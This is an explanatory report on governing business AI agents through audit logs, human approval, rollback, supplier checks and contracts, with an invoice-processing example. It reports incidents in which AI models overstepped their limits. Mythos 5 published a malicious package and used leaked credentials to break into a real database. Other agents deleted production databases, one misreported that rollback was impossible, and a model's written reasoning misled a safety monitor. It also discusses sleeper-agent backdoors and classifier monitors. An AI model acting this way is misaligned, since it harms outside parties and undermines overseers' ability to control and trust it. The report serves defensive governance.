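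Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It had read that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. To register an account there, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

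In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. One was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the company's account. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times, then carried on, got into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information.

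Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because people could not check most of Claude's judgements at that scale.

All the evidence had existed from the start, but in the January case nobody read it for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its new monitor for such tests checks actions as they happen and can block them and alert a person.

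The case is also a hard test of Stone's advice about reasoning. In July Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models had written. By September Anthropic had written that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

It had run several experiments in between. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of 1% of them. The researchers also went back to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as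 before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live made it abandon the original route. The belief it kept writing down therefore does not alone explain its behavior.

Anthropic used the incidents to test a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and Mythos 5's account misled it too, persuading it that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Yet the tool calls include a search for cryptocurrency and an upload to a public library, which would look alarming to anyone who hadn't seen the explanation. Anthropic still trusts the reasoning more than its newer methods because researchers have more experience interpreting it. For a company with fewer researchers, it is safer to start by monitoring the actions.

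### The complaint from Congress

Outsiders first learned of all this from Anthropic's summaries. On 10 August, Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress asked the company to release the logs, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Anticipating the September reversal, they noted that the claim about the models' beliefs seemed to rest on written reasoning, which Anthropic's own research had found often omits what drives a model's behavior, and asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way.

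Anthropic replied on 24 August without providing the logs. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and singled out Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. Casar argued that nobody outside the company could evaluate that assurance "while you withhold the logs".

The 9 September assessment addressed part of the complaint. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and reported that the cybersecurity screen on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic tested the safeguards itself, but METR can examine that test.

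Publishing such logs in full could expose working attacks and victims' credentials, so giving them to an independent examiner is a sensible compromise. An examiner who receives the records months later also needs to know that they are complete, and a hash chain can help with this too. If the company leaves the chain's latest value with an outsider every day, the examiner can confirm that nobody has since removed or rewritten anything. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. Outsiders would then know that something had happened, but they would still need the records to check the company's explanation.

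### Testing the control on the Mythos access

The Discord group kept to harmless requests, so even very good monitoring for dangerous content would probably have missed it. A log of who made each request offers a better chance of detection. Anthropic or the vendor could have checked each use of Mythos Preview against a list of the people assigned to test it and raised an alert for anyone else. Suppose 300 contractors had accounts and 40 were assigned to evaluate the new model. An alert for every first use would have produced 40 false alarms around launch day, and a tired analyst might have dismissed the real one. An alert for unassigned users would have flagged only the contractor.

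Refusing the request would be better, but the alert is useful when the list exists only in a contract or a project manager's spreadsheet and nobody has turned it into entitlements. The alert would also catch mistakes such as a rule that gives every evaluator access to every model.

If the contractor was on the list, the alert would not have gone off. If the others got in by sharing one account, the remaining clue would have been signs of several users. They might have connected from different cities at the same time, or used the account for more hours than one person works. This is weaker evidence, because people travel and leave programs running overnight. Any alert would also have had to reach someone able to act on it, and if the vendor kept the logs, that person may not have worked for Anthropic.

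None of this would have kept the group out on 7 April, but it could have cut the group's access from two weeks to a day or two. The same records could also help to check the story Bloomberg's source told, by showing whether the group sent only harmless prompts and whether it had been using other unreleased models.

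## Human approval, stopping and undoing

An audit log helps only after an agent has acted. Stone's third control lets people step in sooner, by approving high-risk actions beforehand or by stopping and reversing them. This control requires someone to decide first which actions are high-risk.

### Sorting the agent's actions

That decision depends on how much a mistake would cost and whether the company could undo it. The wholesaler might sort its invoice agent's actions into four levels.

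| Level | What the invoice agent might do |
|---|---|
| Act freely | Read invoices and look up orders |
| Act and report | Draft a payment that matches the order and goes to the supplier's recorded bank account |
| Wait for approval | Draft a payment that exceeds the order, or answer a supplier who disputes a bill |
| Never act | Release a payment or change a supplier's bank details |

The agent can draft an ordinary payment without asking because the wholesaler can delete the draft until Maria releases the day's payments. The strict rule described earlier blocks every draft that exceeds the order, but invoices often include a delivery charge that nobody put in the order, so it may be more practical to hold these drafts for a clerk to review.

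An action's potential harm doesn't always match how hard it is to undo. Nobody can unsend an email confirming that an invoice has arrived, but a mistaken one does little harm, so the agent can send it and report it. Blocking a supplier's account could hold up a delivery, but a clerk can unblock it in a minute. Reading can also lead to harm because an agent can later disclose anything it has read, so "act freely" shouldn't extend to the payroll.

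The accounting system enforces these levels. When the agent asks for something that needs approval, the system stores the request and shows it to a clerk. If the clerk approves, the system carries out the stored request exactly, so the agent can't swap the account number afterwards. If nobody answers by the end of the day, the request expires. Nobody can approve actions at the lowest level of the table, which protects the wholesaler from a tired clerk as well as from a deceived agent.

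Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the company's programming agent can take without a check beforehand. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because programmers keep earlier versions and can review each change. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks most other actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions", and Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example.

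### How many people it takes

Suppose an agent takes *N* actions a day, a share *f* of them needs approval, and each approval takes *t* minutes. Reviewing them takes *Nft*/60 hours a day. At 10,000 actions a day and two minutes per approval, reviewing 5% of actions means 500 approvals and about 17 hours of work, or about two full-time employees. Reviewing 30% means 3,000 approvals and 100 hours, or twelve to thirteen employees.

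A company that wants 30% of actions reviewed, or 3,000 requests, but assigns only two people gives them about 19 seconds per action. They will probably keep up, because people can approve things quickly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, one person could review all 3,000 requests in under seven hours.

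### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action allowed 40% of these. Some were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 participants allowed. Excluding the phone call, participants allowed 32%, and seven of them let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

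Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test with plainly dangerous commands. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

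Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so losing a file would not have hurt them, and a business owner might be more careful. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive.

The study also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They rejected only six of the 116 commands it allowed. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

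Reviewers seem to relax over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply getting more lenient in general. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, and if the agents had improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more.

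Training may not help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Most developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents also approved actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one). These figures rely on developers' own accounts of their habits, and those who approve actions without looking closely may have heard of more problems because they use agents more.

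Approval prompts often give people little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of them among the 80, users had approved a prompt that didn't explain what would happen. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. Similarly, a clerk who sees only "Update supplier record 5512?" can't tell what will change.

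### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The usual reply is that people would pay attention if agents asked less often and about things that matter. Some of Anthropic's usage data supports this. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, which proves little because most of those actions are safe. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task. People object when they have something substantial to judge, although many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety.

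*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of approvals. If an agent goes wrong at step 4 of a 30-step task, it has to redo 27 steps if the user checks only at the end, but seven if the user checks every ten steps. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time, then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. The model's checkpoints reduced the time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks save work. But because the study compared them with only one check, it doesn't show that people notice more when they have fewer approvals to give.

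Yan's experiment tested that more directly, with discouraging results. For a second group, an AI model approved the actions it classified as safe and passed only ten of the 18 to the participants. Those ten included all seven that went too far, but the participants still allowed 46% of the seven, slightly more than the group that had to review every action.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked about every action. The group had set 81% of its rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it was asked about. Perhaps having written the rules made participants feel protected. Yan also added participants to this group after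 the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, because nobody had to make a decision at the time.

This is a reason for the wholesaler to move as many actions as possible out of "wait for approval" and into the levels on either side. A classifier can then reduce the number that still need approval. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the Claude Code classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, 10,000 actions a day would produce 40 false alarms, which one person could review in 80 minutes. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports that only about 7% of chats using its classifier are interrupted at all.

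The classifier still allows some actions it should block. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which its agent had done more than the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. A programmer who says "clean up the PR" hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, Maria hasn't authorised a refund by telling the invoice agent to sort out a complaint. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for high-stakes systems.

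When a person has to decide, the prompt should show what the action will do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. The wholesaler could show its clerk the order amount beside the draft amount, and the recorded bank account beside the new one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that prompts also make clear whether the user can reverse the action. It warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

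IMDA also wants companies to audit human oversight regularly. The wholesaler could copy Anthropic's method and slip a fake invoice with the wrong bank account into the queue every few weeks. If the clerk approves it, the wholesaler learns at little cost that the clerk can miss a fake invoice.

### Pausing and undoing

A pause switch stops an agent that is already doing damage, and it has to work outside the model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A reliable switch makes the harness refuse further tool calls and the authorisation server stop issuing tokens, whatever the model writes next. It also has to record where each task stopped, or the wholesaler may end up with an invoice that was marked as processed but never paid.

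Some pauses can be automatic. Claude Code hands control back to the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts down if nobody is there. The wholesaler could pause its agent when the day's drafts reach twice the usual total.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. The simplest method is to keep old versions. If an agent gives 200 invoices the wrong tax code, the accounting system can restore the previous entries. It can do this automatically when a nightly check finds that the totals don't match. Rollback gets harder with delay, because a clerk may have corrected some of the entries by hand in the meantime, and a careless rollback would erase those corrections too.

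A company cannot reliably undo an action once money or information has left it. The wholesaler can ask its bank to recall a payment, but a swindler will probably have moved the money by then. If the agent emails a customer's price list to a competitor, the competitor can delete the file but still knows the prices. The company therefore has to build in a delay before such actions. The wholesaler already has one for payments, which wait until Maria releases them in the afternoon.

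### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026 because there was no delay before a deletion took effect. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the company was using Cursor's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. When the agent ran into a credential problem, it deleted the database to try to fix it. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent did not ask for confirmation. Rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records in an outage that lasted more than 30 hours.

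Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database and gave its own account of the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task needed. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a database that a person deleted through its website, but when a program sent the same command directly, it erased the database at once, with no way to undo it.

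The agent had a rule against destructive actions without the user's approval. It quoted the rule in the apology it wrote afterwards, but nothing outside the model enforced it. A pause switch would not have helped, since nobody can react in nine seconds. PocketOS needed the 48-hour delay, but the route an agent was most likely to take didn't have it.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended the delay to commands sent by programs, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But a delay protects a company only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed because its customers' systems went down. If the invoice agent deleted the records of suppliers that the wholesaler uses once a year, a 48-hour delay would be far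 too short.

An agent can also be wrong about what its owner can recover. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production data and told him that rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's fixes included automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one can't damage the other. The makers of a TV show appear not to have recovered their work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, leaving nothing to broadcast.

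### Whether governance "unlocks speed"

Stone writes that governance "unlocks speed" and that purchasing goes faster for companies that can show their controls in advance. The article cites no measurements of procurement time, delay or rework for either claim.

The studies described above measured related outcomes, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues found that well-placed checks saved time on a task, mainly by avoiding rework. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but after counting the time spent writing the rules, they saved about 13 seconds, which could have been due to chance. Yan expects the benefit to grow over time because people write the rules only once. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its classifier produce about 25% more pull requests, but these customers chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway. If the gain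 is real, it also comes from removing human approvals, and Stone recommends human approval for high-risk decisions.

The claim is therefore plausible for some controls and doubtful for others. Railway's 48-hour delay is almost no burden to a customer and would have spared PocketOS most of a 30-hour outage. Having clerks spend two minutes on every third action would cost a large company a dozen salaries. None of these studies compared whole companies with strong and weak governance or measured how long customers take to sign a contract.

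### Testing the control on the Mythos access

Requiring human approval for an agent's actions would not have affected the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview. The group gave the model its instructions, so if the model had asked before creating each file of a website, a member would have clicked "approve". Rollback would not have helped either, since nobody has reported any damage to undo.

The useful part of Stone's third control is the advice to rehearse escalation. Once Anthropic learned of the access, somebody had to find out which account the group was using, who ran the environment, and who could close the account on a weekday evening. If the members shared the contractor's login, closing it would have shut them all out. If they had other ways in, Anthropic would have had to block Mythos Preview for the whole environment, including legitimate evaluators. A company that has practised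 escalation can make these decisions in minutes.

A rehearsed procedure would probably have saved Anthropic a couple of days at most, because the limited evidence available suggests that the group lost access at about the time Bloomberg's story broke. It could not have shortened the two weeks before that, when nobody at the company is known to have been aware of the group's access.

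## Checking suppliers, models and contracts

To shut out the Discord group, Anthropic had to know who ran the vendor environment and whom to call there. A company with good supplier records can look this up. Keeping such records is part of Stone's fourth control, supplier and model provenance.

### The companies behind the invoice agent

The wholesaler's staff think of the invoice agent as a single product, but several organisations supply its parts.

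| Supplier | What it provides | What a failure there could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Software seller | The harness, on subscription | Invoices and the agent's credentials |
| Model provider | The model | The text of every invoice the agent reads |
| Cloud host | The computers that run both | Anything on those computers |
| Open-source projects | Connectors and other code inside the harness | Whatever the harness can reach |
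| Testing firm | People who set up and test the agent | Whatever their accounts can reach |

Most of these suppliers have suppliers and contractors too. BRYTER's *Addendum Claude*, for example, supplements the software company's contract with its customers. When a customer turns on Claude, Anthropic becomes one of the companies that process the customer's data, and the customer gets the model through Foundry, a Microsoft cloud service. Under the addendum, Microsoft provides only the infrastructure and does not process the content of prompts and answers. The customer relies on all three companies for an answer from Claude but can hold only BRYTER to this contract.

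If every supplier has ten suppliers of its own, the five in the table add 50 more, and those 50 add another 500. The wholesaler can't check 500 companies, so it has to find out how well its direct suppliers check theirs.

Open-source projects are harder to question because there is often no seller. Many harnesses connect models to other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP and bypassed security checks in a program from Amazon Web Services. Fixes existed for the five flaws they had made public, but many of the others still had none in late November. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. A flaw in a connector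 is still serious for the wholesaler, because the connector links the agent to the accounts.

### How a supplier check works

The wholesaler starts with an inventory that records what each supplier provides, which systems and data it can reach and through which accounts, who at the wholesaler is responsible for it, and when its contract ends. Payment records can help find forgotten suppliers, although they won't show free tools. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to also record which AI models are inside each product. The models can change without a new purchase. For example, a document-scanning service that the wholesaler approved years ago may have started sending every page to a model provider after an update.

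The company should then rank suppliers by what they can access, not by what they cost. Suppose the wholesaler has 60 suppliers and a full check takes two days, so checking them all would take 120 working days. If only eight can access money, credentials or personal records, full checks on those eight take 16 days, and spending an hour on each of the other 52 takes another six and a half days.

For the top group, the wholesaler asks for evidence. A common form is a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic makes such reports available through its online compliance centre. These reports are more useful than a questionnaire the supplier fills in about itself, but the supplier decides which systems the audit covers and may leave out the controls at its own suppliers. A demonstration can better answer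 a narrower question, such as whether an ordinary tester can open the payroll agent. The wholesaler could ask the testing firm to log in with an ordinary tester's account and try to open it while someone watches.

The wholesaler has to repeat the check because the result goes out of date. An annual check is easy to schedule, but checking after changes matters more. A new subcontractor, a new model or a wider permission should each prompt a new check of the part that changed.

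The last step, removing access when the work ends, is easy to forget because nothing stops working if nobody does it. The wholesaler has to close the testers' accounts, revoke their tokens and ask the firm to delete the sample invoices. It also has to find out when individual testers leave the firm, which may happen months before the job is finished. Comparing open accounts with the firm's current staff list once a month would catch most of these departures.

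### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 outsiders again got into Anthropic's systems through its suppliers, this time with Anthropic's permission to look for weaknesses. Cathedral, a security startup that four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier, used AI agents for the search. It worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT.

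Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached data including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it).

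Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it shut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Both companies had reasons to present the episode in their own favor, since Cathedral sells security and has a $1.4 billion valuation to justify, and Anthropic was a few weeks from its stock market debut.

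Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about how long the hack took. Cathedral says it took less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. Both could be true if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt. Anthropic's version makes the agents look less impressive but strengthens the case for supplier checks, because the attackers failed against Anthropic's software and then succeeded against someone else's.

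Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting third-party applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). The case also shows why ranking by reach matters. A company might treat sales or HR software as routine, yet internal messages about models could contain details like those that helped the Discord group guess an address. Nobody has publicly named the software or the flaws, so other companies that use the same products cannot tell from public accounts whether they were exposed too.

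### What a bill of materials can show

A supplier inventory lists companies, while a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a program, usually with each one's name, version and supplier and the other components it depends on. After the LiteLLM compromise in March, a company with up-to-date SBOMs could have searched them for the two malicious versions in minutes. The SBOMs would not have helped anyone detect the compromise beforehand. They probably would not have listed Trivy either, because LiteLLM's developers used that scanner to build their package but did not ship it with the package.

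Two widely used formats, CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, now have fields for AI models and datasets as well as ordinary code.

| Subject | What the formats can record | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The developer, and the earlier model it started from | Whether the developer has named the real starting point |
| Training data | Names and descriptions of datasets, known biases | Whether the list is complete, or what a model learned from the data |
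| Version | A version number, and a hash of the model's files | Changes to anything outside those files |
| Behaviour | Test results, intended uses, known limitations | Behaviour that nobody has tested |

The developer fills in these fields, and many are optional. A hash does prove that the file a company downloaded is the one the developer published, but it doesn't show whether the file is safe. Customers of a hosted model such as Claude never receive the files, so they have nothing to hash and must rely on the provider's version name.

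An AI product can change while its version name stays the same. Before Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July after a three-week absence, it trained a new classifier to screen requests. The classifier blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one and sent them to a weaker model. A bill of materials that listed only "Claude Fable 5" would not have shown this change. A useful one would list the screening system as a separate component, but customers can do this only if the provider gives that system a version number.

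Hidden behaviour is the hardest gap to close. Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and the model's bill of materials could have been correct in every field.

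### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

This uncertainty is behind an argument in Washington about open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company that makes Cursor. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to build up its own open models.

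It is reasonable to worry about hidden behaviour, because nobody can rule it out by reading a model's weights. But Hubinger and colleagues' experiment did not depend on where the model came from. An American developer, or someone who had tampered with its training data, could also plant hidden behaviour. If a model is Chinese, deliberate tampering is more of a concern for an American defence contractor than for a wholesaler.

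Two other risks, sharing prompts with the developer and losing access to the model, depend on who runs it. A company that uses the Chinese developer's online service sends its prompts to the developer, while one that runs downloaded weights on its own servers need not. A company that has the files also keeps the model if a provider or a government shuts down a service, which American customers had reason to value after June.

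A bill of materials would help to enforce the chairs' proposed ban, but only if sellers filled it in honestly. Suppose the wholesaler's software seller downloads a Chinese model, trains it further on invoices and sells it as "InvoiceReader 3". The wholesaler could win a federal contract without knowing that its accounts department used a Chinese model. To find out, it would need a contract with the seller that requires the seller to name the original model and to ask its own suppliers for the same information.

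Provenance therefore helps more in deciding how much to trust a model than in deciding whether it is safe. The wholesaler can give a model of doubtful origin fewer permissions. This works well for an agent that only drafts payments, but less well for one that writes software, because a flaw in the code remains after the agent has finished.

### Contract terms and whether a small customer can get them

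The wholesaler wants five written commitments from any company that supplies its AI: control over which subcontractors see its data, prompt notice of security incidents, a right to audit, warning before the model changes, and compensation when the supplier causes a loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use its models, are a useful test because they are public. They incorporate Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, which covers personal data.

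| What the wholesaler wants | What Anthropic's published terms offer |
|---|---|
| Control over subcontractors | 15 days to object to a new one that processes personal data; silence counts as consent |
| Notice of incidents | No general duty in the main terms, although customers must promptly report a compromised account |
| Audit | No right in the main terms; audit reports are available separately |
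| Notice of model changes | 30 days for changed terms or prices, but no such period for models |
| Compensation | At most the fees of the previous 12 months, with lost profits and lost data excluded |

The right to object to a subcontractor is weaker than a veto because it only requires both sides to look for a solution in good faith. It also concerns the handling of personal data, not who may use a model. Anthropic accepts responsibility for what its employees, agents and advisers do with a customer's confidential information, which includes prompts and outputs. Each side must destroy the other's confidential information on request, though copies may remain in backups.

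Customers have to tell Anthropic more than it has to tell them. They must cooperate with reasonable requests about who they are and how they use the service, and they are responsible for everything that happens under their account. If someone stole the wholesaler's key and ran up a large bill, the wholesaler would owe the money. For personal data, the gap on incidents is narrower than the table suggests, because European law requires a company that processes such data for another company to tell that company about a breach. But an invoice agent also handles plenty of confidential information that isn't personal, which this rule doesn't cover.

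If the wholesaler spends $300 a month on the model, Anthropic's liability is limited to $3,600. Suppose a prompt injection leads the agent to pay a swindler $18,400. Even if Anthropic were entirely at fault, it would owe less than a fifth of the loss, and proving fault would be difficult. Anthropic provides the service "as is", does not promise accurate outputs, and makes the customer responsible for deciding when a person should review them.

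The limit applies to both sides, but each has promised to defend the other against certain lawsuits without limit. Anthropic covers claims that its service or outputs infringe somebody's intellectual property. The customer covers claims about the data it submits and its misuse of the service. If the agent sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger and the supplier sued, the wholesaler would be more likely than Anthropic to pay.

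These terms are unsurprising, because a provider that accepted unlimited liability for every payment its customers automate would have to charge far more than $300 a month. But they mean that contracts with a large provider do little to protect a small company from an agent's mistakes, so the company has to rely on the approval rules and the check on bank details.

Large customers can get different terms. Both sides must sign any change to the terms other than Anthropic's own updates, which implies that some customers negotiate. The version of the terms that the reseller Carahsoft uses for US government buyers refers to federal rules on advertising and attaches the data processing addendum to each order. Banks and other regulated businesses also persuaded Anthropic to change its data retention plans, but it took three months of shared complaints.

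The wholesaler probably can't get any of the five terms from Anthropic beyond what is already published. It has a better chance with the software seller, because a customer of its size may matter to that company. It could ask the seller to report incidents within two days, name the model and its version, and give notice before switching models. Compensation will be harder to get, because the seller would face the same limits when trying to recover money from Anthropic. A seller that promises more is relying on its own funds or its insurance, and the wholesaler should ask which.

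### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a service immediately if the law prohibits it from providing that service, and it owes customers nothing for the consequences. This clause became important soon after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order prohibited any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they connected, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

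The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Albergotti reported suspicion about a China-linked group as another reason for the order, and Anthropic's account doesn't rule that out.

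Customers could not have predicted the order and had little basis for judging whether it could happen again. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what criteria it had used, whether it had tested other companies' models against them, and who could decide to restore access.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its direct customers the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that some American members of Project Glasswing had kept their preview access throughout, while other customers used Opus 4.8 instead. The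 article mixes up the models in places, but its account fits Anthropic's statement that the order affected only two models.

McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, describes European and Asian businesses as locked out of their AI infrastructure for the full period "with no recourse". Customers on Anthropic's standard terms did have no recourse, but the claim that businesses were locked out is exaggerated. Most of Anthropic's models still worked, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built anything essential on it. The same order would have done much more damage a year after release.

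Most contracts provide for a supplier's negligence and for natural disasters, but a government order is neither, as Terms.Law explains. If a customer points to a promise about uptime, the supplier can answer that a suspension required by law isn't an outage. Gartner's *First Takes* advises companies to check all their AI contracts for clauses on model availability. Better wording might get the wholesaler a refund, but its invoices would still go unprocessed.

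That takes a fallback plan. Steptoe, a law firm, recommends that nothing critical depend on a single tool or model. Gartner says work that needed the best model available should go back to people, while other work can move to another model. In June, an older Claude model would have been enough for the wholesaler. A second provider would also protect the wholesaler from an order against Anthropic as a whole, but it would be another supplier to check and would see the same invoices.

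Forrester warns that models behave differently, so switching between them can require changes to a system's design. The wholesaler could run a few hundred old invoices through the second model every quarter, compare the drafts with the correct payments, and repeat its tests for prompt injection. It should also ask its software seller to do the same, because without a working fallback from the seller, the wholesaler would be stuck even if it had a contract with another provider.

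Companies also need to prepare for people to take the work back. At 400 invoices a week and six minutes each, a 19-day suspension would leave clerks with about 1,090 invoices, or about 109 hours of work. Two clerks could manage that alongside other duties if they still had permission to enter payments and remembered how.

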